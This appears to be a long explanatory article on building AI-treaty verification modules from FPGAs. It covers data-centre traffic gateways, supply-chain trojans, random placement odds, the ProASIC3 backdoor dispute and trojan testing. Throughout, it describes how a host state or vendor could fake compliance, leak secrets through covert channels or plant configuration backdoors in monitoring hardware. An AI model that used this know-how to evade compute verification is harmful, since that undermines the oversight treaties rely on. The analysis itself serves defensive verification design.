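# FPGA-based verification modules for AI treaties, with logic loaded after manufacture

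## What an FPGA is and what a treaty verification module must do

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit is set after manufacture. It contains a large array of small logic cells and switchable wires, which the buyer configures into a working circuit by loading a file. The same model of FPGA may process packets in a stock exchange's network or radar signals in an aircraft. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), by contrast, has a single circuit that the factory fixes in the silicon.

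This difference could be useful in agreements on artificial intelligence. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train or deploy AI, each would want evidence from inside the other's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. Electronic devices would do much of the checking, and neither state has good reason to trust chips that the other's companies designed or made. FPGAs could partly solve this problem, on the argument that a factory cannot target a design it has never seen. The strength of that argument depends on which parts of the chip are controlled by the file loaded after manufacture, and on what the device has to do.

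### The parts of an FPGA

The basic logic cell is a lookup table (LUT), a small memory that stores the output for every combination of inputs. A table with two inputs, A and B, needs four stored bits. The inputs work as an address: they steer a selector, which passes one of the four bits to the output. Suppose a device has to compare two copies of a number, bit by bit, and raise a signal wherever they differ. One cell can handle one pair of bits if it holds these values:

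| A | B | Stored bit (the output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers call this function exclusive-or, or XOR. The same cell computes AND if the right-hand column holds 0, 0, 0, 1. If the column holds four zeros, the cell never signals a difference, so changing two bits is enough to disable the comparison. Four stored bits allow 2⁴ = 16 functions, and a table with *k* inputs stores 2^*k* bits and can compute any of 2^(2^*k*) functions. Many current FPGAs use six-input tables of 64 bits each, and a mid-range part such as AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P has 522,720 of them. The factory builds only the memory and the selector for each table.

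Beside each table sits a flip-flop, a one-bit store that holds the result until the next tick of the chip's clock. Wires run between the cells and meet at switches, and stored bits determine which wires connect. Engineers call this array of cells and wiring the fabric.

Most FPGAs also contain fixed blocks, which do common jobs faster or in less space than lookup tables could. Memory blocks hold larger amounts of data, arithmetic blocks multiply and add, and clock managers generate timing signals. Input and output circuits connect the chip to other devices, often through very fast transceivers for network links. Some models include complete processors. The loaded file can connect and configure these blocks, but it cannot alter their internal circuits. The manufacturer therefore knows before any logic is loaded what a memory block or a transceiver does, but not what a given design will use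 it for.

The bitstream is the file that sets every cell and switch, and so defines the circuit. The configuration circuits, a fixed part of the chip, receive the bitstream, check where it came from, decrypt it and install it. They have to work before any design is present, and no bitstream can replace them.

Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language and compile it into a bitstream, usually with software from the company that designed the chip. *LiHA* (2026), a scheme for authenticating the senders of network traffic, shows the usual sequence on an FPGA network card. The engineers used one program, Vivado, for synthesis (translation into logic cells), placement and routing (the choice of positions and wires), timing checks and generating the final bitstream. They also inserted Vivado's logic-analyser circuits into the design to sample its internal signals while real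 traffic flowed.

### Where the chip keeps its configuration

FPGAs store their configuration in three main ways, and in a treaty device the choice affects who could later change the circuit.

The largest and fastest FPGAs use static random-access memory (SRAM), which loses its contents when the power goes off. An SRAM device therefore has to reload its bitstream at every start, typically from a separate memory chip on the same board. Whoever controls that chip or the power supply has an opportunity to interfere at each restart. Flash-based devices keep their configuration on the chip when the power is off, so they start without an outside file, but an authorised user can still erase and rewrite them. Some devices combine the two by storing a copy in on-chip flash and transferring it into SRAM cells at start-up. Programming an antifuse device creates permanent connections between wires, so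 the owner can set the circuit only once.

The permanence of antifuse suits some treaty designs but not others. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a device that sits with an AI chip and checks how the chip's owner uses it. The rules inside the device must be changeable whenever enough of the agreed parties approve, so an antifuse chip could not serve there. It could serve in devices that only record network traffic, for which Cankaya (2026) recommends minimal, non-programmable logic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya would put anything that has to change with the rules in a separate, closely guarded computer cluster.

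### What the module would do in a data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) contains the most detailed design for a recorder. It places a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The host state, whose data centre is under inspection (the "prover" in this literature), wants to protect its models and its customers' data. The inspecting state (the "verifier") wants to know that no undeclared work leaves the building.

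The host's equipment decrypts each user's request and passes it to the gateway. The gateway first overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender may choose freely, such as port numbers, because a cheating host could hide messages there. The replacement values must be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections, and neither state may choose them alone. Each state's equipment therefore commits to a random number. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them with XOR, so neither state can steer the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that a sender could encode in the gaps between them.

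It then computes a hash of the packets' contents, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes and from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later the inspecting state challenges some of the hashes, chosen at random. The host must feed the matching data into a secure cluster, where computers rerun the declared work and compare the results. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random challenges catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges would detect misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96% probability, however much traffic the data centre carries.

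Traffic between the AI chips inside the building is far heavier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, notes that a device tapping such a link would have to log a random sample. At 100 gigabytes a second, a complete record would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The paper lists network taps as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, alongside security features inside the AI chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

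A module may also sign its records with a secret key, so that the inspecting state can tell a genuine hash from a forgery. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, describes a tap that timestamps, hashes and signs everything it receives. The later working paper removed the timestamps because the last digits of a precise time could carry a hidden message; each state instead notes when a hash arrives. A key can also establish a device's identity or rough location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe chips that answer queries from servers around the world. The response times limit how far the chip can be from each server, but anyone who extracts the key can fake the answers.

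Petrie and Aarne's "guarantee processor" would monitor an AI chip's work, check it against agreed rules and, in the stronger versions, stop the chip from running. They estimate that new AI chips with this hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier of AI development. They therefore also consider add-ons for existing machines, such as a replacement network card. An off-the-shelf FPGA suits an add-on because nobody has to design and manufacture a new chip first.

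Even a gateway that works exactly as intended can let hidden data through. AI systems can give slightly different outputs for the same input, and a host could hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak at most about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the outputs exactly reproducible would close much of this channel, but putting a better chip in the gateway would not.

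### What the proposals say about chips that rivals do not trust

Every proposal of this kind has to address supply-chain security. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and they assume attackers with the resources of a state. According to Baker and colleagues, if only the manufacturer is suspect, inspectors can take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer under an electron microscope and compare them with the published design. If the designer is suspect too, they must also establish that the design contains no back door. An inspecting state that supplies and operates the equipment has a simpler task, because it can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results.

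*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes three ways to produce a device that rivals could accept. States could scrutinise an existing design, which is quick, but commercial chips seldom face threats this severe, and subtle weaknesses can survive review. They could design a new device together and justify each choice to one another. Or each bloc could supply its own chip built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the chips' outputs differed. The third option would still need an enclosure that both blocs trust, to protect the part that compares the outputs.

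Cankaya thinks the field should largely give up on the mutually trusted chip. The working paper cites an attack in which researchers changed only the doping of the silicon, the trace impurities that set its electrical behaviour, without adding gates or moving wires. The change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also says that three decades of nuclear arms control research produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal ASICs.

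The gateway avoids the problem by using a passive optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together. The splitter copies the light going to the inspecting state into a second fibre for the host. The host recomputes each hash from its own data, so it sees at once if anything else is sent. Both states can check the splitter with a microscope, and it contains no logic that could hide a malicious function.

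This is a strong objection to basing a treaty on any single chip, FPGA or otherwise, but the origin of chips still matters. In the gateway, each state still relies on some processors of its own, and a state that buys them abroad has to worry about whether it can trust the seller. The gateway design is also new. Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem how the device should raise an alarm when two processors disagree, in a way that is secure against a hostile state. An FPGA whose logic is loaded after manufacture could therefore serve as a chip that both states accept or, less ambitiously, as one that a single state can rely on even though a foreign company made it.

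### FPGAs in the existing proposals

Several of the 2026 texts call for FPGAs by name. Cankaya and colleagues plan to build their gateway from FPGA-based taps and hash processors. They have only simulated it in Python so far, and they say the setup still needs empirical validation. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants at a workshop on AI treaty verification considered building demonstration taps from either smart network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom FPGAs, which have better security properties. The most advanced device Cankaya knows of for scrubbing hidden messages from traffic is a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya writes that a treaty would probably need something more resistant to supply-chain attack, "such as a purpose-made FPGA", but that nobody has yet built the scrubber in FPGA logic.

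FPGA taps are ordinary equipment outside AI. The German stock exchange uses dozens of them to capture and timestamp trading traffic. Most of these authors favor them because they can process traffic quickly without software. A circuit that parses and hashes packets has no operating system for an attacker to break into.

Infodas, a German company, sells a network card for classified systems, approved up to the SECRET level for German, EU and NATO use. Cankaya reports that the card's FPGA gets its design in a secure facility after fabrication, as a defence against hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit that usually lie dormant until triggered. The card is a precedent for an easier problem, because Germany and its allies can agree on who runs the secure facility. Two rival states would have to agree on who writes, compiles and loads the design, and the AI verification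 papers do not examine those questions in much depth. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on FPGA security, which developed around the needs of military and commercial buyers.

### Two harms, and who could cause them

A tampered module can report that a cheating host is complying, or it can leak the host's secrets to the inspecting state. Cankaya and colleagues address both risks by requiring that the host be unable to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic and that the inspecting state be unable to extract the host's proprietary data.

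To fake compliance, the host needs a module that keeps producing plausible hashes that still match when a challenge comes months later. Breaking the module is not enough, because the inspecting state notices if the hashes stop. The host could also steal a copy of the signing key and use it to sign an invented log on any computer.

The risk from leaks depends largely on the size of the secret. The module handles prompts, answers and perhaps model weights in readable form, and a trojan could try to leak them through the timing of the module's hashes, faint changes to the light on the fibre, or deliberate failures that convey one bit each. A hidden channel of a thousand bits a day would need about 22 million years to carry a one-terabyte model, but only about six hours to carry a 256-bit encryption key.

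Baker and colleagues also warn of sabotage. A module in the path of the traffic could cut the data centre off, and one with control over the AI chips could shut them down. Such an attack would be damaging but easy to notice, whereas false reports and leaks are most useful to an attacker while nobody notices them.

Six parties have an opportunity to tamper:

| Party | What it handles | How it could tamper |
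|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The design of the blank FPGA, including the configuration circuits | Build in a back door that passes every comparison with the official design |
| Foundry | Manufacture of the chip | Add or alter circuits, or change the doping |
| Software supplier | The compiler and ready-made circuit blocks | Insert logic that the agreed design does not contain |
| Shipper | Chips and finished boards in transit | Swap or modify them |
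| Host state | The building, the power supply and the traffic | Open the module, disturb it electrically or send it a trigger |
| Inspecting state | Often the supply of the module and its keys | Deliver a module that does more than the parties agreed |

The FPGA vendor often also supplies the software. Engineers on the *LiHA* project had a logic analyser added to their design, which shows how easily extra circuits fit. A malicious compiler could add similar circuits that nobody requested.

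The six should not be treated as independent. Cankaya assumes that, in the worst case, a government and all its domestic companies act as one, so a vendor's or foundry's nationality matters more than its place in the supply chain. For example, an American FPGA with a back door known to the US government could expose China to espionage if it is installed in a Chinese data centre under American inspection. The same chip could help the United States cheat if it is installed in an American data centre under Chinese inspection.

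## Deciding what the factory's ignorance of the design protects

The idea that a factory cannot target a design it has never seen goes back at least to *Trusted Design in FPGAs* (2007), which Steve Trimberger wrote for designers of sensitive government systems. These designers wanted ordinary commercial chips, which offer newer technology at lower cost, but feared that someone in an increasingly international supply chain would copy or alter their designs. Trimberger worked for Xilinx, an FPGA vendor that stood to gain sales from his conclusion. Later researchers nevertheless built on the argument, and it is the main reason to consider FPGAs for a treaty.

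### Trimberger's argument

An ASIC's design passes through the company that makes the masks (the stencils for printing circuits on silicon), the foundry, the packaging company and the shippers between them. Anyone at these stages can study the circuit and work out where to change it. With an FPGA, these companies handle only the blank array. The buyer loads the design in a secure facility after the chip has arrived and passed its tests. Trimberger compares this to installing programs on a computer after it leaves the factory. Someone at the factory may have tampered with the computer, but they had no access to the programs.

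Because the buyer loads the design after manufacture, nobody can steal it at the factory. An attacker can still alter the blank array in the hope of affecting whatever the buyer loads later, which American defence guidance calls a blind attack. But the attacker does not know where to put the malicious logic, so the attack works only if the buyer happens to use an altered cell for something important.

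The buyer can lower the attacker's odds further with triple modular redundancy, which means building three copies of a critical circuit in different parts of the chip and taking a majority vote on their outputs. The attacker then has to corrupt at least two of the copies in the same way.

Trimberger concedes that the security circuits in the configuration part of the chip would be a better target, because they do the same job whatever design the buyer loads. But they are a very small fraction of the chip, so verifying them fully is much easier than verifying the whole device. The cost can also be spread across every design that uses the same model of FPGA.

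Selling the same chips to other customers provides a further safeguard, because an attacker who does not know which chips will reach the sensitive buyer has to tamper with all of them. Most end up in commercial products, where thousands of users might run into the fault. Manufacturers inspect returned chips carefully, and the production volume is large enough for testers to take many chips apart.

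Two of these steps look weaker in a treaty than in Trimberger's setting, and one is the claim about the security circuits. The Xilinx 7-series is among the most thoroughly studied FPGA families, and researchers have analysed its key storage down to individual transistors. Yet in 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published a way to decrypt its bitstreams without the key. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, an essay on a device that uses these chips, reports that the device's engineers easily bypassed the three researchers' suggested countermeasure. The flaw appears to have been an honest mistake, but it shows that a serious weakness in a small circuit can go unnoticed for years.

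The other weak step is the inspection of returned chips. The manufacturer carries it out, so it won't reassure a state that suspects the manufacturer. Trimberger's list of possible adversaries includes mask makers, foundries, packagers and shippers, but not the FPGA vendor.

### Delayed logic design and the Precursor computer

Güneysu, Markov and Weimerskirch, in *Securely Sealing Multi-FPGA Systems*, call the principle "delayed logic design" and explain what the buyer has to do for it to work. The buyer should pick chips at random from the manufacturer's whole output, for example by buying anonymously or through intermediaries, so that the manufacturer cannot prepare special ones. The buyer should also randomise placement and routing, so that each chip holds the same circuit in a different arrangement. This can happen at the last minute, and several configurations can use the same cells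 in turn. If a trojan has a general trigger, such as a date, other customers will very likely notice it before it does the buyer much damage.

Güneysu and colleagues also assume that the design software is trustworthy, and they admit that this is a "non-trivial" assumption.

Precursor, a mobile device for secure applications such as private messaging, applies the same principle for individuals. Its developer, the hardware engineer Andrew Huang, gave it an FPGA instead of a ready-made processor. Users compile the processor design themselves and load it onto the FPGA. In his security conference talk *Precursor*, Huang (2020) says this "delays the binding of the CPU core to the hardware". Users can also change their circuit to work around a weakness discovered later in the FPGA's fabric, whereas the owner of an ASIC would have to replace the chip.

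In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang explains that a random number in the source code changes the position of the logic at each compilation, so a back door in a few cells is of little practical use. He likens this to the way operating systems load programs at unpredictable memory addresses, which takes little effort and hinders attackers but is "not bulletproof". Huang acknowledges that users still have to take some things on trust, because Xilinx does not publish the design of the silicon and, at the time of writing, the project depended on the company's proprietary compiler.

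### Working out the odds

A simple example shows how much random placement can achieve. Suppose an FPGA has 50,000 lookup tables and an attacker at the foundry has altered 50 of them. The treaty logic contains 200 critical tables, such as those that compute hashes or handle the signing key. If the compiler places these at random, each has a chance of 50 in 50,000, or 0.001, of landing on an altered table. The chance of at least one hit is

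1 − (1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

A larger chip lowers the chance of a hit, to about 2% with 50 altered tables among the 522,720 on AMD's KU15P. Even after a hit, the attack succeeds only if the alteration does something useful to the attacker in a place the attacker did not choose.

Suppose the designers build all 200 functions twice on the smaller chip, place the copies independently and make the module raise an alarm whenever they disagree. A false result then passes only if tampering affects the same function in both copies in the same way. The expected number of functions affected in both copies is 200 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0002, so the chance that this happens to any function is about 1 in 5,000. With three copies and a majority vote, the expected number rises to 0.0006 because any two of the three could fail together, but the module can keep working when one copy fails.

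The circuit that compares the copies is a weak point. Its last table outputs the result, and there is a 0.001 chance that this table is placed on an altered one. An attacker who disables the circuit still needs a hit in the copy whose output the module uses, which has a 0.18 chance. Together these add about 0.00018 to the risk, nearly doubling it.

Duplication protects the inspecting state well against false reports, but it almost doubles the chance of an opening for espionage against the host state. Two copies contain 400 critical tables, and the chance that tampering hits at least one of them is 33%. If an altered table leaks the data that pass through it, one hit in either copy may be enough, and the two copies' outputs will still agree.

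Suppose a treaty uses 100 modules, and the attacker has altered the same 50 tables on every chip. If all the modules share one layout, there is an 18% chance that all 100 contain a hit. If each has its own layout, about 18 can be expected to contain a hit, and at least one almost certainly will. A host that knew the layouts and the altered cells could work out which modules were vulnerable and send its hidden traffic through those. Fresh placement therefore works best with duplication, which reduces the expected number of double hits across all 100 modules to 0.02.

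### Where the estimate fails

The calculation assumes that the attacker alters tables one at a time. But the vendor's engineers draw one tile, containing some cells and their wiring, and repeat it across the chip, so an attacker who changes the master drawing can alter every lookup table at once. The fraction of altered tables is then 1 instead of 0.001, and every critical function uses an altered table wherever the compiler puts it. Duplicates of a function on the same chip all have the same fault.

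It remains uncertain how the attacker would trigger the altered tile. The tile is present in every product that uses the chip, so it has to stay dormant in nearly all of them and act at a useful moment in the treaty module. It would have to detect that moment from the few signals that reach it, although the attacker could not know in advance what those signals would mean.

*Threat modeling for FPGA software backdoors* (2014), a post on a hardware security blog, gives reasons to think this would be hard. The foundry does not know which cells will hold sensitive data, how that data will be formatted or which pins will serve as inputs. The author doubts that anyone could make a general trojan simple enough to escape even casual inspection without badly slowing the chip. Huang similarly argues that a widely effective attack would enlarge the silicon enough to be visible on an X-ray.

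That is a good reply to an attacker who adds circuits to every tile, because even a small addition takes up a lot of space when repeated thousands of times. It does not work against the doping attack that Cankaya cites, which does not change the chip's size. But an attacker who changes only the doping can use only the transistors already in the tile, and so has fewer ways to build a trigger.

The blog post describes the fixed blocks as a more realistic target. A memory controller or a transceiver does much the same job in every product, so the foundry knows in advance what passes through it. The author suggests building memory controllers from ordinary logic cells, connecting them to unusual pins and moving fast transceivers to separate chips. A treaty gateway could follow some of this advice, but it needs transceivers to handle links of 100 gigabits a second. If they are moved to another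 chip, somebody has to vet that chip too.

Commercial customers also offer less protection than Trimberger and Güneysu and colleagues suggest. They would notice a trojan that acts on a certain date, but probably not one that waits for a rare input, because no ordinary customer would ever send it. An attacker would struggle to deliver such an input to many military systems, but a treaty module processes the host state's traffic all day. If the host is also the vendor's home state, the same government could arrange the tampering and send the trigger.

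### When both states read the design

The buyer in Trimberger's paper loads a "secret bitstream" and never shows it to the manufacturer. Treaty partners cannot keep their logic secret in this way. Baker and colleagues propose, among other measures against hidden functions, that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs and vet them together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise calls for a fully open and auditable design. If governments work closely with their domestic companies, as Cankaya assumes in the worst case, the vendors and foundries will have the design as soon as the governments do.

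Baker and colleagues see a case for keeping some details of verification confidential, because a host that knows all the tests can prepare for them. The inspecting state could withhold some of its methods for analysing the records. It could hardly hide part of the module's circuit, because the host would then be letting an unknown circuit handle its models and its customers' prompts.

Without secrecy, the protection has to come from timing and random placement. Timing protects a chip that the foundry finished before anyone wrote the treaty logic. The foundry's government may read the whole design afterwards, but by then it cannot change the silicon. Random placement protects a chip even if the attacker knew the design when making it, because the attacker cannot tell which cells will perform which function. As the tile example shows, random placement helps only against changes to particular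 cells.

Nuclear arms control has a precedent for relying on timing. Inspectors may one day need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works, so researchers have built devices that measure the object's radiation and show only a pass or a fail. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. At least three earlier prototypes contained FPGAs. One of these was Kütt and Glaser's own, and its bitstream and circuit board were partly proprietary.

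Kütt and Glaser therefore built a new device around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, running in an Apple IIe computer. They consider it implausible that anyone at that time planted a fault that has stayed hidden and would defeat an inspection system nobody had yet specified. In 300 test measurements of two to three minutes each, the device clearly distinguished a reference source from a slightly different one. They also suggest that confirming the age or origin of the parts could itself be evidence that the parts are trustworthy.

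An FPGA gives a much smaller head start, perhaps a few years instead of forty. Researchers have already published plans for FPGA devices that hash the traffic of AI data centres, so a hostile vendor can guess that a treaty module will contain network logic and a standard hash function. Timing protects only features the vendor could not predict, such as the circuit's exact structure and how it uses the chip's pins and memory.

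#### Replacement chips and special orders

Chips wear out, and a treaty may last many years. If 3% of 1,000 modules fail each year, the parties will need about 300 replacements over a decade. If they order these from a later production run, the foundry will have had access to the treaty logic before making the chips, so timing will no longer protect the original design. Random placement will still protect it, but not against a change to the repeated tile.

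The states can partly restore the protection by buying the new chips first and then revising the structure of the logic, so that the foundry has seen only an outdated version. The revision would have to go beyond minor corrections, and both states would have to review it again.

If the states place a special order for several thousand FPGAs for treaty use, the vendor knows exactly which chips to alter. It could put a trojan in only that batch, so no commercial customer would ever encounter the fault. Cankaya's suggested "purpose-made FPGA" for cleaning network traffic might be simpler to inspect than a commercial chip, but it has the same drawback, because it would have no other users and its purpose would be obvious from the start.

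#### The vendor's second role

The foundry sees only the blank chip. The FPGA vendor usually also writes the compiler, which processes the complete design and places each function on the chip. *Threat modeling for FPGA software backdoors* treats a malicious compiler as a separate and more capable adversary. Even on a computer without internet access, such a compiler could recognise common circuit blocks or cryptographic functions and modify them.

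Trimberger's answer is to extract the circuit from the finished design and compare it with the original. This works well against added or missing logic, but it may miss a compiler that builds exactly the right circuit and puts the critical functions on cells the same vendor has altered. The chance that a critical function lands on an altered cell would then rise from 18% to near certainty. The factory's ignorance of the design is therefore much stronger protection against a foreign foundry than against a foreign vendor.

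### Buying early, drawing at random and recompiling

The states have three practical measures for preserving what ignorance they can:

| Measure | What it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stock before the states agree on the logic | Changes aimed at the particular treaty circuit | Changes that work with many designs; swaps during storage |
| Drawing chips at random from commercial stock | A special batch for treaty modules | Changes to every chip of that model |
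| Recompiling with fresh placement for each device | Changes to particular cells | Changes to the repeated tile or fixed blocks; a malicious compiler |

Buying the chips early is probably the most valuable measure, because it does not depend on the compiler and protects against any attack that requires knowledge of the final circuit. The same chips also protect later versions of the logic, since they were made before any of those versions. But the buyers have to choose a model before they know how large the circuit will be, so they should allow plenty of spare capacity, especially if they intend to duplicate the critical parts. They should also buy enough replacements for the life of the treaty.

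Somebody then has to guard the stock, possibly for years. Huang warns that couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers can tamper with hardware after it leaves a trustworthy factory. Cankaya and colleagues also mention swapping the silicon inside a chip's package, which would let an attacker pass off a new chip as an old one. Storing the stock under both states' seals would reduce this risk, and inspectors could check samples again before installation.

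Buying chips from commercial stock is more complicated for two states than for the single buyer Güneysu and colleagues had in mind. Buying anonymously keeps the vendor from preparing special chips, but it also gives the buying state a chance to swap some of the chips it bought. One solution is for the state that distrusts the vendor to buy more chips than the treaty needs, without saying what they are for. The other state then chooses at random which to install and which to take apart. If 1% of the chips differ from the rest in a way that inspectors can see, examining 300 will reveal at least one with 95% probability. But if the vendor has altered all the chips in the same way, comparing them with one another won't reveal the change.

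Recompiling costs less than buying a large stock, but it produces a different bitstream for every module, and the states have to check each one. They also have to agree on how to choose the random seed that determines the placement. If one state picks the seed alone and knows which cells are altered, it can try seeds until it finds a layout that suits it. In the example above, it would need on average about six attempts to find a hit in a single copy and about 5,000 to find a function hit in both copies, and it could easily run that many compilations.

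The states could prevent this by generating the seed jointly, with the commit-and-reveal procedure that the gateway uses for packet headers. They should do this only after the chips are in joint custody and they have fixed the versions of the treaty logic and the compiler, because a later change to any of these would give one side another chance to influence the layout.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude from a survey of countermeasures that no single technique is sufficient and recommend several layers of defence. The three measures combine well because each closes a gap in another. Random placement cannot stop a tile change designed for the treaty circuit, but early purchase makes up for this. If a vendor guesses the purpose early, random drawing makes it harder for the vendor to single out the treaty's chips. A vendor that put a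 general weakness into every chip before anyone proposed a treaty could still defeat all three measures, so the states would also have to examine the chip itself.

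## Finding tampering that works whatever design is loaded

Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues (2014) published the first reply to Trimberger, *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices*, and believed theirs was the first analysis of trojans in FPGA hardware. A fuller version, *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks* (Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues, 2016), disputes Trimberger's argument point by point. It argues that some attacks do not depend on the design. Triplicating circuits takes too many resources to do everywhere, and it fails if the attacker targets the circuit that counts the three copies' votes. A trojan that steals a key can pass every test of the security circuits, because they still work correctly. Even if testers find no trojan in the chips they destroy, the remaining chips may contain one.

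### Parts that every design uses

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues classify FPGA trojans by what activates them and by what they do. Some are always on, but ordinary factory tests catch these easily. Others activate only under a physical condition, such as temperature, or a logical one. Logical triggers can be design-dependent or design-independent. A design-dependent trojan is triggered by values that come from the loaded design, such as the contents of a lookup table. The attacker has to guess which values will occur, so each trojan is unlikely to activate, but the attacker can scatter many across the chip. A design-independent trojan is triggered by something that happens in every design, such as the passage of time.

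A trojan's effect can be a malfunction, either logical or physical, or a leak of information. The paper discusses four main targets:

| Target | Possible harm | Likely result in a treaty module |
|---|---|---|
| Clock manager | The circuit runs too fast and makes errors | Wrong or missing hashes, which the inspecting state would notice |
| Input and output blocks | Outputs stop, or a short circuit damages the hardware | A dead module, which is also easy to notice |
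| Key storage and decryption | The bitstream key or the design leaks | A stolen key, while every output stays correct |
| Logic cells and memory blocks | Stored values change or leak | A false result or a leak, if the trojan lands somewhere useful |

These targets are easier to find in an FPGA than in an ASIC because the clock managers and other special blocks stand out from the repeated fabric.

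The clock manager and the input and output blocks are less useful targets for a treaty cheat than the key or the logic. Physical triggers would suit a cheat well, though, because the host state controls the building's cooling and power supply and could use either to activate a trojan without sending the module unusual data.

### A mechanism built blindly and aimed later

In all these examples, the attacker decides at manufacture what the trojan will do. An attacker could instead add a general mechanism for reading or rewriting the chip's configuration, without knowing anything about the treaty logic. Years later, once both states have published the design, the attacker could study it and decide what to read or change.

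Such a mechanism would defeat most of the protections that rely on the manufacturer not knowing the design. Buying chips before the states write the logic would not help, because the mechanism works with any logic. Random placement would not help much either, since an attacker who can read the configuration can find where the compiler put each function. Duplicating a function would add little protection against an attacker who can rewrite the configuration, since they can change both copies as easily as one.

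A disputed real case involves the ProASIC3, a flash-based FPGA that the American company Actel designed in 2002 and launched in 2005. Microsemi later took over Actel. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) examined the chip in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, and chose it because of its reputation for security and its use in military and industrial systems. Actel advertised that nobody could read the configuration back out of a programmed device, and its documentation said the chip had no function for doing so.

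Skorobogatov and Woods studied the files that Actel's software produced to learn which commands the chip accepted through its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing chips. They then tried other commands and measured the chip's power consumption as it responded. One undocumented command required a 128-bit key. They extracted the key in about a day with a new and very sensitive measuring technique, and estimated that conventional equipment would have taken about 2,000 years. The key gave them access to the configuration and let them reprogram protected memory. They report the same feature in Actel's other flash-based families.

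Microsemi denied that the feature was a backdoor. In a statement quoted in eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company called it an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis that was "disabled in all shipped devices". Microsemi said only a customer who supplied their own passcode could enter it. The researchers replied, in a statement carried by the electronics news site Evertiq, that Actel did not tell customers they had to program a special fuse to protect the feature with both the passcode and the second key. Since Microsemi said it checked that the facility was off before shipping, SecurityWeek asked what kind of devices the researchers had tested.

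The disagreement is partly about words. Skorobogatov and Woods accept that chips need undocumented test commands, and they reserve the term "backdoor" for access to a customer's protected design, not for the other hidden functions they found. They argue that this access was deliberate, because Actel's design software contained traces of the feature and it formed part of the chip's security scheme. That is good evidence that engineers built it on purpose, but it does not show that they meant to spy on anyone. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, a web page last updated in 2013, Skorobogatov says that Microsemi confirmed the feature was the factory test interface. He also rejects press reports that his paper with Woods had accused Chinese manufacturers of planting it.

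A treaty partner would have little reason to care whether the weakness is a backdoor or a test interface. A test interface that bypasses the customer's protection gives whoever holds the key the same power as a backdoor, and a vendor that wanted a backdoor could describe it as a test interface. Skorobogatov adds that the weakness is in the silicon, so only a new chip design can remove it.

The case also weakens the argument that ordinary customers would notice tampering. The ProASIC3 had been on sale for about seven years before anyone outside the company reported the feature, even though the chip was used in many critical systems. The researchers needed only about two weeks to scan the chip, but they could start from a known port and the commands in the vendor's software. A mechanism that waits for a message in ordinary network traffic would offer no such starting point.

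The host would still need a way to reach the mechanism. In the ProASIC3 this was the test port, which the states could leave unconnected inside a sealed enclosure. But the treaty module has to accept network traffic and, at some point, a bitstream. The circuits that receive the bitstream can have flaws even if nobody planted them.

### Testing for triggers

The most direct way to find a trojan is to trigger it. Testers load a configuration, apply inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. This is difficult because there are so many possible triggers.

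Mal-Sarkar and colleagues begin with a two-input lookup table, which stores four bits. Suppose a trojan activates when two of those bits have particular values. The attacker can choose the two bits in six ways, and each pair can hold four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 or 11), so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible triggers. Testing each one separately takes 24 configurations.

According to the paper, fewer configurations are enough, because each one tests all six pairs of bits at once. Five are sufficient: 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Whichever two bits the trojan monitors, these patterns include all four combinations of their values.

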